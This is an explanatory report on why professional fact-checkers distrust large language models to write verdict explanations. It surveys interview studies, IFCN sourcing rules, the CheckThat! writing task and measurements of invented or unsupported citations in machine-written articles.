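# Why professional fact-checkers distrust large language models to write verdict explanations

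## What a fact-checking article must do, and how a language model is asked to write one

Fact-checkers test public statements against evidence and publish the result. The statement is called the claim, and the fact-checker's judgement of it is the verdict, which can be a label such as "false" or "misleading" or a full sentence. The verdict explanation, usually part of a longer article, sets out the argument from the evidence to the verdict. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce fluent explanations on request, but professional fact-checkers generally do not trust them with the job. They say the models invent arguments and sources, lack the background knowledge to judge evidence, miss what a speaker meant, and summarise evidence where they should argue from it. How much weight these objections deserve depends on what the article is for and what researchers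 have a model do when they test it.

### Who fact-checkers are and how they work

The term "fact-checker" covers two jobs. Internal fact-checkers check their own news organisation's reporting before publication, to catch errors and protect the publisher from liability. Independent fact-checkers, the subject of this report, examine what politicians, news outlets and social media users have already said in public. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) gives Snopes, the Polish group Demagog and the Indian group BOOM as examples.

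The field is small and short of money. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, across 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a US journalism institute. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 member organisations. About 60% were nonprofits, 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Time-saving tools appeal to such teams, and 53% had built AI into their work in some form. While 77% used it for research, only 31% used it for "writing or editing", a category that includes both correcting a sentence and drafting a page.

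Fact-checkers around the world follow much the same four steps. A team first chooses a claim from posts spreading on social media or tips from readers. It then looks for evidence in court documents, official statements, datasets and original footage, and calls someone who knows the subject if no document settles the matter. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed treated this second step as the core of the job. The third step is the verdict, which is often a collective decision. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article is published. Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, publish a verdict of a sentence or more instead of a one-word label, so they can specify which part of the claim is accurate. The fourth step is writing the article.

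### What the code of principles asks

The IFCN's code of principles governs how signatories carry out those steps. The British organisation Full Fact helped to develop the code in 2016, according to its *International networks* page. Any legally registered organisation that regularly publishes non-partisan fact-checks may apply, unless a state, party or politician controls its editorial work. An outside assessor tests each applicant against 31 criteria, and the network's advisory board reviews the assessment.

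Two of the five principles in the IFCN's current text, *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, apply directly to the article. Under the first, which covers sources, signatories identify the source of all significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, with links where the material is online. They use primary sources, meaning the original record, dataset or recording, wherever suitable ones exist, and explain why when they use a secondary source such as a news report. They also check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They may withhold details about a source only to protect that person's security.

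The other principle concerns method. Signatories choose claims mainly by their reach and importance, and explain the choice where possible. They try to contact whoever made the claim. They also present both the evidence that appears to support the claim and the evidence that appears to undermine it, so an article cannot present only the evidence that supports its verdict.

The IFCN justifies these demands on the grounds that unsourced or biased fact-checking can increase distrust in the media and in experts. The five principles contain no rule about AI, so the same criteria apply whether a person or a language model drafts the text. A signatory that publishes a link that doesn't work or leaves out contrary evidence therefore breaches the standards on which its membership depends.

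### What practitioners expect to find in the article

The code leaves the writing fairly open, and house styles differ. To find out what good articles have in common across organisations, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues interviewed four experienced fact-checkers for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2026). Above all, the fact-checkers wanted an article to clarify the claim, so that readers know how far it is true and understand why. The article should also address every likely interpretation, since a claim can be accurate on one reading and wrong on another.

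The experts also wanted the article to cover who made the claim, in what setting and what people there took it to mean. An article usually opens with this background, moves on to the arguments and closes with the findings. One expert added that some organisations require an explanation of why the claim deserved checking, based on where it was spreading and what harm it could do. This requirement is the least settled, because other organisations publish acceptable articles without it.

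Interviewees in both studies spoke most strongly about transparency. One of the experts who spoke to Sahnan and colleagues insisted that readers must be able to verify everything from the listed sources. Among the fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study, the most prominent theme was replicability, the reader's ability to repeat the check. A Polish fact-checker described articles that direct readers to a particular website, then to a database, then to a page number. Another avoided paid AI-detection tools because her readers could not run them. When writing the article, fact-checkers still leave out the dead ends in their research and present only the steps from the sources to the verdict, which readers can repeat.

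That route differs with the verdict. For a false claim, the writer presents the evidence and traces the source of the error, perhaps a misquotation, selective use of data or invention. A misleading claim is harder to explain because much of it may be accurate. Suppose a minister says that burglaries have fallen by 20% since her party took office. If police statistics show a rise, the article can put the real figure next to the false one and look for the source of the mistake. If the statistics do show a 20% fall, but burglaries had been falling at the same pace for a decade before, her figure is correct. The writer then has to state the conclusion listeners will draw, that the government caused the fall, and explain why the figure does not support it. One fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues summed up the logic of a "misleading" verdict as "this doesn't prove what you think".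 Such explanations need more context and run longer. For an "unverifiable" verdict, some writers lay out all the available evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader.

Many claims fall between true and false. Sahnan and colleagues tested their system partly on 987 claims from published fact-checks. Of these, 394 (40%) were labelled "mostly true", "half true" or "barely true", and another 49 were labelled "misleading". A writer, human or machine, who can handle only clearly true or clearly false claims would therefore be of limited use.

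For years, computer scientists worked on producing justifications rather than full articles. A justification explains in a paragraph or so why a claim received its verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes one early method that picked a few sentences out of a finished fact-check, so it needed the article that a fact-checker would want help writing. Later systems wrote the paragraph from the evidence documents instead. Even a good justification leaves out most of what the interviewed experts asked for, such as the claim's origin, its possible readings and the answers to counter-arguments. It is also much shorter than a full article. The human-written articles in the test collection described in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) average 2,105 words.

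### How a language model produces text, and what retrieval adds

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge collection of text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer the way they want. The basic process of generating text doesn't include checking whether a sentence is true, so a true statement and a false one can receive similar scores if they fit the preceding text equally well.

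A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors the tokens with the highest scores. If candidate token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all candidates *j*. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to appear. Truong and Tian set the temperature to 0.2 when they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write fact-checking articles. At that setting, the same one-point lead makes a token about 148 times as likely. A low temperature makes the output more predictable but not more accurate, because it leaves the scores unchanged.

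Without retrieval, a model can draw only on patterns from its training, which may have ended before last week's speech. Retrieval addresses this by using a search component to find relevant documents and place passages from them in the prompt. The model can then work from the sources' wording and figures and attach a link for the reader to check. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 199 papers and found that most systems still find evidence with conventional search methods or a mixture of these and language models.

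Hasan and colleagues use retrieval to select passages from an existing collection of documents. Their program splits each document into overlapping two-sentence passages. One small model converts the claim and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the claim's. A second model then reranks the top passages, processing each one together with the claim. The program takes one passage from each source before taking a second from any, so that one long document cannot crowd out the rest.

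Relevant evidence can be filtered out before it reaches the writing model. In the collection that Truong and Tian examined, each claim came with 2 to 94 documents, and the longest document had over 148,000 words. Their filter scored each document's relevance from its first 256 tokens, roughly the opening paragraphs. A long report could therefore be discarded even if it had a decisive table on page 40.

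### The writing task as researchers define it

Sahnan and colleagues define the task as writing a full fact-checking article from a claim, its verdict and the documents that the fact-checker consulted for that claim. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, adopted the same definition for CheckThat!, a yearly competition in which research teams build systems for a common fact-checking problem, and also required citations in the running text. The competition's 2026 test set has 1,158 claims, with an average of 7.8 documents each.

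This setup tests only the last of the four steps in a fact-checker's work, the writing. A human has already chosen the claim, found the evidence and decided the verdict, and the model receives all three. A good result would therefore show that a model can write up a finished investigation, but not whether it could conduct one. Because a human has already made the hardest decisions, a bad result counts more heavily against the model.

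The model does not get everything the human fact-checker had. Some of the collected web pages contain only menus, cookie banners or a notice that the text is for subscribers. A phone call to a ministry may leave no web page to collect. The input also includes no record of the search, so a model can list the sources but has no basis for telling readers which database the fact-checker opened or which terms she typed in. It therefore cannot fully provide the replicable account that practitioners value most.

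The model receives a written instruction filled in with the claim, the person who made it, the verdict and the selected passages. Truong and Tian say that supplying the verdict makes the model write "toward a known conclusion". Hasan and colleagues saw a danger in this, so they told their model to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict instead of explaining it away. They ask for an opening sentence on what the claim says, the verdict in the second or third sentence, the evidence point by point and a closing summary, all in 250 to 450 words. They do not ask the model to explain where the claim came from or why it matters. Truong and Tian capped their articles at 1,024 tokens, which is fewer than 800 English words. Both systems therefore aim for much less than a professional publishes. QRAFT, which Sahnan and colleagues built from three cooperating language-model agents, comes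 closer because its planning agent works from a list of preferences based on what the experts said they wanted.

*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) explains that the competition's ranking averages four automatic measures. One compares the article with the human-written one, three sentences at a time, to check whether each text's content follows from the other's. Two more use a small language model to judge, yes or no, whether a cited document supports the sentence citing it. The fourth is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites at least once. Truong and Tian raised their score on this measure by having a program append a sentence listing the sources that had no usable text.

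Galat and Rizoiu went further and took second place with a system in which no language model wrote any prose. A program filled in a template consisting of an opening line, one sentence copied from each source after the words "According to", and a conclusion. The average score fell when they instead had language models of 8 and 30 billion parameters write the whole article, in trials on 29 and 50 claims. Their template amounts to a list of quotations with links, which no fact-checker quoted above would accept as an explanation of a verdict.

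## What fact-checkers said in interviews, and how far it can be generalised

The four objections to machine-written explanations come from the same interviews in which Sahnan and colleagues asked only four fact-checkers what a good article should contain. How well their views represent the profession depends on how the researchers phrased their questions and whether larger studies found the same complaints.

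### Four experts and their reasons for distrust

The researchers interviewed the four experts, all from leading fact-checking organisations, one-on-one for about an hour each. They first asked what the experts expected from a fact-checking article and what challenges they foresaw for AI in writing one. They then gave them a sample case, a claim that a conspiracy theorist had regained a banned Twitter account in December 2023, along with its verdict ("true") and the web pages used as evidence. The experts described the article they would want and guessed what an AI system might miss. They then read an article on the claim by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and commented on its quality and usefulness.

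Sahnan and colleagues sorted the experts' doubts into four reasons for distrust. The last column of this table separates what the experts had seen themselves from what they predicted.

| Reason | What the expert said | Expert | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Language models "make up arguments and non-existent URLs" to fit the verdict | P1 | Experience |
| Lack of world knowledge | "AI does not have access to world-knowledge like humans do", so it may struggle to see which evidence is relevant | P4 | Prediction |
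| Missing context | AI "does not distinguish between what was said and what was implicitly meant" | P3 | Prediction |
| Poor presentation of evidence | AI "would just give a summary of the evidence" | P3 | Both |

Hallucination, meaning output that a model fabricates or that its evidence does not support, is the best-supported reason for distrust. All four experts described it as a known fault of language models. P1 had seen models invent arguments for their own assessment of a claim when the evidence clearly contradicted it. In the writing task the researchers later defined, a fact-checker supplies the verdict, so a model is less likely to end up defending a wrong one, though it could still invent support for a correct one.

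P3 also spoke partly from experience. AI systems had given him summaries of the sources instead of explanations of the verdict, and he expected future systems to have the same problem. The doubts about world knowledge and implied meaning may well be correct, but the paper's account of the interviews describes no case of a model failing in either way.

### How much weight four interviews can bear

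The interviewers asked four experts what challenges they foresaw for AI, which encouraged them to list problems. None of the prepared questions asked what AI might do well, although the experts could give praise when asked about the sample article's usefulness. They described four kinds of problem, but may not have concluded that the problems outweigh the benefits.

Most of the fact-checkers interviewed also knew of no tool suited to writing fact-checking articles. Those who had tried AI had used general-purpose systems and found that a person had to step in. Their distrust is therefore based mainly on chatbots, not on a system built for the job and given the fact-checker's own evidence. The sample article did little to make up for this, because it was a single text about a true and fairly concrete claim, and implied meaning matters most when a claim is accurate but misleading.

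The paper's table attributes the remark about non-existent URLs to P1, but the text attributes it to P3, so it is unclear whether one or two of the four experts had come across fake links. All four raised hallucination, but the paper doesn't report how many shared each of the other concerns, and the quotations for two of those come only from P3.

The experts' experience also predates every model released since spring 2025. The journal version of the paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers first posted it in March 2025. Interviews like these can show that experienced practitioners hold a concern and how they reason about it, but cannot establish how common the concern is or whether it still applies to today's models.

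### Do larger studies find the same complaints?

Several research teams have interviewed more fact-checkers about AI, though none focused on article writing. *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024) draws on two rounds of interviews with Nordic fact-checkers, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (Wolfe and Mitra, 2024) draws on interviews across six continents a year later. *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) covers France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece. The most recent interviews are in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), a University of Oxford study.

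| Study | Interviews held | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dierickx and colleagues | Before and after November 2022 | 17, at 4 Nordic organisations | How fact-checkers engage with AI tools |
| Wolfe and Mitra | October 2023 to January 2024 | 38, at 29 organisations | Opportunities and limits of generative AI |
| Cuartielles | May to July 2024 | 20, at 19 organisations | Uses of AI, training and perceived risks |
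| Warren and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 10, on five continents | What automated tools should explain |
| Sahnan and colleagues | By March 2025 | 4 | What an article needs and whether AI can write it |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | May to September 2025 | 29, at 28 organisations | How fact-checkers use generative AI |

Fact-checkers have complained about invented sources ever since ChatGPT became widely available. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants called its output "largely unusable" because it would "just make up sources", though that comment is now dated because it concerns the models of 2023. Six of the ten people in the study by Warren and colleagues described bad experiences with using chatbots to find evidence. One of them, a Ukrainian journalist, had tested ChatGPT with questions about her country's public figures and received wrong answers.

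In 2025, fact-checkers were still reporting hallucinations and sources they could not trace. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), which draws on the Oxford interviews, notes that participants had encountered fabricated sources and citations while working. These reports are better evidence than a prediction because the participants used generative AI professionally, but they don't show how often the models failed. Newer models have also appeared since.

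The remarks that support the doubts about knowledge and context are more specific than the original objections, because they concern local politics, culture and language. A fact-checker whose organisation works in several parts of Africa told Bozkurt and colleagues that social media companies develop their AI in one part of the world and use it everywhere, so it misinterprets questions or takes them out of context. Three of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said that the tools worked well in English but poorly in languages with little training data, especially local African ones. These remarks partly support P4's worry about world knowledge, but they bear less directly on P3's point about what a speaker implies.

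Fact-checkers elsewhere seem to welcome the summarising that P3 complained about. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study found ChatGPT more useful for summarising and sorting evidence than for finding it. The two views are compatible, because a summary can help a fact-checker get through a long document and still fail as an explanation for readers, who need to know why the document counts for or against the claim.

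### Who the interviews leave out

The six samples total 118 people, but they are not all independent sources. At least six organisations, including Agence France-Presse and Maldita.es in Spain, took part in both Wolfe and Mitra's study and Cuartielles'. Two of Cuartielles' interviewees, Irene Larraz of Newtral in Spain and Giovanni Zagni of Pagella Politica in Italy, also co-wrote the paper by Sahnan and colleagues. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field, but it makes agreement between the studies weaker evidence than it seems.

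The Oxford researchers interviewed only people who worked for a signatory of the IFCN's code and reported using generative AI at work. The interviews therefore leave out fact-checkers who refuse to use it, and cannot show how many there are. But the restriction also helps show whether distrust comes from unfamiliarity. Most of the four experts in the central study knew of no suitable writing tool, which could explain their distrust. That explanation fits the Oxford participants less well, because they use generative AI and still want a person to check its output.

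Wolfe and Mitra, Warren and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues all held their interviews only in English, which also limited who could take part. Fact-checkers who don't speak English well may be the ones English-centred tools serve worst, so these studies could understate that problem.

Recruitment also shaped the samples. Warren and colleagues advertised on mailing lists, on social media and at an international conference, during a summer of major elections. They received more than 200 spurious replies and 31 genuine ones, which led to ten interviews. No new themes emerged after the eighth, which suggests they had heard the main kinds of answer to their questions. It doesn't show what share of fact-checkers would give each answer.

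Cuartielles came closest to covering a whole population, because 19 of the 21 organisations he approached took part. But each organisation chose its own representative, often a director or senior editor, and the study names every representative. People speaking on the record for their employer may stay close to its official position.

### What fact-checkers already use AI for

The distrust does not extend to AI in general. Every organisation in Cuartielles' study had used it to some extent, and seven of the 19 had built their own tools. The most common use was monitoring. Newtral's ClaimHunter, for instance, picks out factual statements in politicians' posts on X and sends them to the team, which decides whether to investigate. Fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues tolerated mistakes in such tools because a bad suggestion does little harm and there are other ways to find claims.

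Fact-checkers routinely use AI for transcription and translation, and some also use it for research. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants had a model write Google searches in languages the participant couldn't speak, which would otherwise have taken hours. Another asked GPT-4 where photographs were taken and sometimes got the correct answer or a useful hint. A third had ChatGPT summarise 200 headlines from websites with a record of spreading misinformation, and received the summary by email every six hours. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation told Warren and colleagues that he uploaded long documents to customised versions of ChatGPT and asked questions about the contents.

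Bozkurt and colleagues report that participants in the Oxford interviews also used AI to find claims that someone had already checked, to avoid repeating work. Some organisations offer chatbots that answer the public's questions about suspicious claims.

Fact-checkers use language models for several tasks on an article's text while still making the argument themselves. Some of the people Wolfe and Mitra interviewed used ChatGPT to polish their prose or rearrange dense reports for easier reading. One had built a small program around it to catch misspellings and geographical errors, because readers who notice simple mistakes lose trust in the rest. Others generated titles for search engines or turned finished fact-checks into audio for short videos.

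Much of this pattern fits the advice Nikita Roy of the International Center for Journalists gave at a fact-checking conference in June 2024. She advised fact-checkers to use generative AI for "language tasks", such as translating stories or drafting headlines, and to avoid "knowledge tasks", in which the model answers questions from its training data (Poynter, 2024). When a person supplies the text, they can compare the output with it.

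The rule is harder to apply to summaries, because a reader who hasn't seen the original may not notice what the model left out. Writing a verdict explanation is even harder to classify. It resembles a language task when a fact-checker supplies the evidence and the verdict, but the model still needs knowledge to work out which facts matter and how they bear on the claim.

### Where they draw the line

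Every participant in Wolfe and Mitra's study treated human review of AI-generated content as non-negotiable. The Oxford participants held broadly the same position nearly two years later. A South Asian fact-checker told Bozkurt and colleagues that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false".

Fact-checkers disagree more about using AI for drafting. Many of Wolfe and Mitra's participants were deeply uncomfortable with the idea of AI writing fact-checks. One used ChatGPT to generate story ideas but never to write. Another, the one who had complained about made-up sources, imagined training a model on published fact-checks to draft new ones, but only on topics that don't require deep scientific knowledge and only if a person reviewed the text.

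By 2025, X was introducing AI systems that propose Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. This gave the Oxford researchers, Bozkurt and colleagues, a real case to ask about. They asked what participants thought of using generative AI for this purpose, a more neutral question than one about foreseeable challenges, and the answers included both benefits and risks. Participants said that AI could help to draft notes and combine several contributors' input, provided that people supervised it. However, writing a note of a few sentences is a much smaller job than writing a fact-checking article.

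Practice also varies, with nearly a third of the organisations in the IFCN's survey using AI for some kind of writing or editing. Written rules offer a further check on what people say in interviews. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reported on a research project presented at a German conference, in which researchers compared fact-checkers' views with the guidelines of 18 organisations and found no fundamental discrepancy. The guidelines require human oversight and often prohibit automated content production. A rule that binds staff is stronger evidence of a shared norm than a remark in an interview, although a ban on automated production may still allow a person to rewrite a machine draft.

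This caution is partly about reputation. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said of fact-checkers that "it's hard for us to come back from a big mistake". Two others said that 90% accuracy would not be enough. At that rate, an article with 20 factual statements would have only about a 12% chance of being free of errors, assuming each statement's accuracy is independent of the others.

Fact-checkers also have a stake in the answer, and people whose jobs are at risk may judge a replacement harshly. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that the platforms' move towards community-based checking affects fact-checkers' authority and future relevance, and Fengler describes the insistence on human responsibility as partly a defence of professional authority. The criticism may still be right, but this stake is a good reason to compare it with measurements of what the models produce.

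### Objections that better accuracy would not remove

Some objections would remain even if a model never made a mistake. AI companies train their models on large amounts of published text, including the work of journalists and fact-checkers. One participant told Wolfe and Mitra that many organisations wondered whether they would be paid for it: "Are we going to be compensated?" This is a practical question because the field is so short of money. The grievance could grow as models improve, because a chatbot that explains verdicts well might draw readers away from the articles it was trained on.

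A participant who handled sensitive investigative material preferred open-source models where possible, because the organisation did not want its unpublished work to become training data. Cost also matters, particularly to small teams. A fact-checker at a seven-person company doubted that the company could afford a subscription to a better-resourced organisation's tool.

Colleagues' attitudes can also hold back someone who is willing to use AI. The participant who had built the error-catching program told Wolfe and Mitra that the biggest challenge was "how to communicate this in a department" where people feared for their jobs. Another saw a generational divide in local newsrooms, where some colleagues were not yet comfortable appearing in videos, let alone working with AI. A fact-checker in such a workplace may avoid a machine-written draft, or keep quiet about using one, for reasons that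 have little to do with its quality.

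## Invented arguments and sources that do not exist

Of the experts' four objections, hallucination is the easiest to measure. Anyone can open a link and see whether the page exists, but an invented argument takes longer to catch because someone has to read the source and compare it with what the model wrote. Newer models with search tools or a supplied evidence set now produce few links to pages that never existed, but they still often attach a real link to a sentence the page does not support.

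### How a model writes an address that leads nowhere

Language models learn the patterns of web addresses in training. Suppose a model is writing about the minister's burglary claim without any documents in its prompt, and it has just produced the words "according to official figures". In its training data, a link often comes next. The model begins the address with the name of a government site that appeared there many times. A folder called "statistics" is a likely continuation, followed by a year and a few words such as "burglary-annual-report".

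The model writes a web address in pieces, each a reasonable guess given the pieces before it. It does not contact the website while it writes, so it can produce an address where nobody has put a page. One wrong word or digit usually breaks the link. If an address has five uncertain pieces and the model gets each right 80% of the time, the whole address will be right only about a third of the time.

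*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this account. In the study, models had to supply references without web search. When they fabricated one, it was rarely a fake reference already circulating in the literature. Models that had simply memorised other people's bad references would have repeated them more often.

Retrieval helps by putting the correct addresses in the prompt for the model to copy, but the model can still write one from memory. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suggest that research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, may also invent a plausible address by blending patterns from several pages. They could not confirm this without access to the companies' systems. Some links are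 dead only because websites have moved or deleted the pages.

### How a supplied verdict can steer the argument

When a fact-checker gives a model the verdict, that verdict influences every sentence the model writes. If the verdict in the prompt is "false", the model is much more likely to write an article explaining why the claim is false than one objecting that the evidence supports it. Training models to follow instructions strengthens this tendency.

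This does little harm when the documents contain a clear reason for the verdict. Problems arise when they don't, perhaps because the decisive fact came from a phone call or because the verdict is wrong. Suppose a fact-checker mistakenly enters "false" for the burglary claim, although the police statistics in the prompt show the 20% fall. The model might write that "revised figures show a much smaller decline", which fits the verdict and resembles sentences in many real fact-checks, but no revised figures exist. Later sentences then have to fit this one too, so the next may describe how the police revised their data and cite a link for it.

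P1 had seen models argue against clear evidence, but it is harder to say how often supplying a verdict causes this. Sahnan and colleagues always gave their systems the published verdict, so their results do not show what happens when the verdict and the evidence conflict.

### Misread evidence, added facts and false reasoning

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, sorted the errors in machine-written explanations into nine types. In one of their examples, a Facebook post attributed a list of political jokes to the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. Fact-checkers found no evidence that he wrote the list and traced it to a blogger called Fritz Edmunds.

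A model can misread the evidence, for instance by crediting a list to "Fritz Foxworthy". It can also add claims that aren't in the evidence, such as a statement that web users credited Elon Musk. An editor can catch a misreading by rereading the source. An added claim takes more work because it may still be true, so the editor has to search elsewhere or delete it.

False reasoning is easier to overlook when the verdict is right. A draft might correctly call the burglary claim misleading but argue that police figures are unreliable, when the real reason is that burglaries were already falling before the minister's party took office. An editor who only checks that the article reaches the agreed verdict would miss the false argument. Kim and colleagues have separate categories for incoherent reasoning and for conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

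Their paper is also the source of the often-repeated figure that 80% of explanations contain hallucinated details. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, a claim, its verdict and the evidence, and asked for an explanation without showing it any examples (a "zero-shot" prompt). Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test checked 20 of the explanations and found a total of 25 errors in 16 of them.

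With a sample of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The errors counted also included true but irrelevant evidence, so a flawed explanation did not necessarily contain anything invented. Asking the model to reason step by step made the explanations worse, and only one in 20 was free of errors. The result was a fair warning about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about current ones.

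### How often systems cite outside the evidence

Sahnan and colleagues measured invented sources with a simple ratio:

hallucinated-citation rate = cited web addresses that are not in the claim's evidence set ÷ all cited web addresses

The researchers compared a plain GPT-4o-mini prompt, QRAFT (their system of planning, writing and editing agents) and Storm, which is designed to write Wikipedia-like articles. They restricted Storm to the same evidence documents. The last column covers 240 Snopes claims that they chose because none could be judged completely true or completely false.

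| System | All 1,227 claims | 987 older claims | 240 harder claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o-mini prompt | 2.30% | 1.89% | 3.93% |
| Storm | 1.63% | 1.58% | 1.83% |
| QRAFT without its editing stage | 3.51% | 3.86% | 2.09% |
| Full QRAFT | 1.29% | 1.25% | 1.46% |

These rates are low, given how strongly the experts complained about non-existent links. Unlike the chatbots the experts had tried, these systems were given the evidence, and even a small, cheap model from 2024 used the supplied addresses about 98% of the time.

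The editing stage seems to help, since removing it nearly triples QRAFT's rate of hallucinated citations. In the version without editing, the researchers varied how many times the planning agent could send a draft back. The rate was 4.17% with one round, 7.03% with three, 3.51% with five and 4.04% with seven. These figures don't show a steady improvement, although the paper describes more rounds as reducing hallucinated citations. If changing one setting can move the rate by three points, a gap of less than one point between Storm and QRAFT may not mean much.

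Two stripped-down versions of QRAFT have no rate of hallucinated citations because they cited pages by title only, without web addresses. One lacked the list of preferences based on the expert interviews, and the other lacked the step in which the planning agent checks the draft. Their articles contain no hallucinated citations under this definition, but they would fail the transparency test that fact-checkers care about most because readers have no links to follow.

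QRAFT also cited more of the available sources, over 90% compared with only about 30% for the plain prompt. Suppose a claim comes with ten sources and an article cites each source it uses once. At the measured rates, 100 articles from the plain prompt would contain about 7 addresses from outside the evidence set, and 100 from QRAFT would contain about 12. Each QRAFT citation is more reliable, but an editor would still find more bad ones in QRAFT's articles because they contain more citations.

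### What the measure misses

The measure counts any address outside the evidence set as hallucinated, although the model may have reproduced the address of a real page from its training data or copied a link from one of the documents. It also accepts any address from the set, even if the page has nothing to do with the sentence.

An invented draft with ten citations shows how far apart the possible counts can be. The draft explains why the burglary claim is misleading.

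| Citation | Address exists | In the evidence set | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: police data and reports, used correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6: one city's figures, cited for a national trend | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7: a news report, cited for a quotation it does not contain | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8: a statistics office page the fact-checker had not supplied, used correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
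| 9: an article about car theft, also not supplied | Yes | No | No |
| 10: a ministry page that never existed | No | No | No |
| **Total passing** | **9 of 10** | **7 of 10** | **6 of 10** |

The hallucinated-citation rate is 30% because citations 8, 9 and 10 are outside the set, although only one address is invented. The rate counts citation 8 as hallucinated, though it is useful and may even be the best source in the draft, but not citations 6 and 7, which would mislead a reader. If a program deleted the three outside addresses, the rate would fall to zero, but two of the remaining seven citations would still be wrong.

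The third count matters most to a fact-checker because the IFCN's code calls for sources so that readers can repeat the work. The second count is still useful for finding the pages that no one on the team has read.

### Do the links exist?

How often a model invents sources depends heavily on the material it can draw on, and fabrication remains common without search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports that 10.2% to 98.4% of references were fabricated, depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. A fact-checker who asks a chatbot for sources from memory therefore still runs the risk that P1 and P3 described.

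Web search helps chatbots avoid inventing sources, but it did not solve the problem in 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, tested eight chatbots that could search the web. Researchers gave them excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Several of the chatbots still made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites.

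Rao and colleagues measured how often cited web addresses were invented. Their program requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages. They counted a dead address as a broken link if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages they counted as invented may once have existed.

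Between 3% and 13% of the addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic counted as invented under this test, depending on the system. Between 5% and 18% were dead, whether invented or not. Most of the systems were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Google's research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%. It cited about 113 addresses per question, so a single report would contain roughly 15 invented ones.

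OpenAI's research agent did much better, at 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. The paper concludes that research agents invent more addresses than chatbots with search, but it tested only two agents, and one of them accounts for the difference. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, which would make sense if the models were writing some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

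In a second test with newer models, dead links were relatively rare in answers about journalism but more common in answers about medicine, where they made up 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links. Fact-checkers who cover health claims would see more dead links than average.

Later results are better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports with links. At least 94% of the links worked for every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159.

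In the closest recent match to the writing task, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models 30 scientific papers at a time and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten of them. Even without an editing stage, no model invented more than 1.2% of its references on average, slightly better than QRAFT's 1.29%. The comparison is loose because these models saw titles and abstracts, which are much shorter and cleaner than the web pages a fact-checker collects.

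### Do the pages support the sentences?

Onweller and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence citing it. The leading companies' models cited pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time, but their support rates were much lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4, whose links were almost perfect, had a support rate of 48%.

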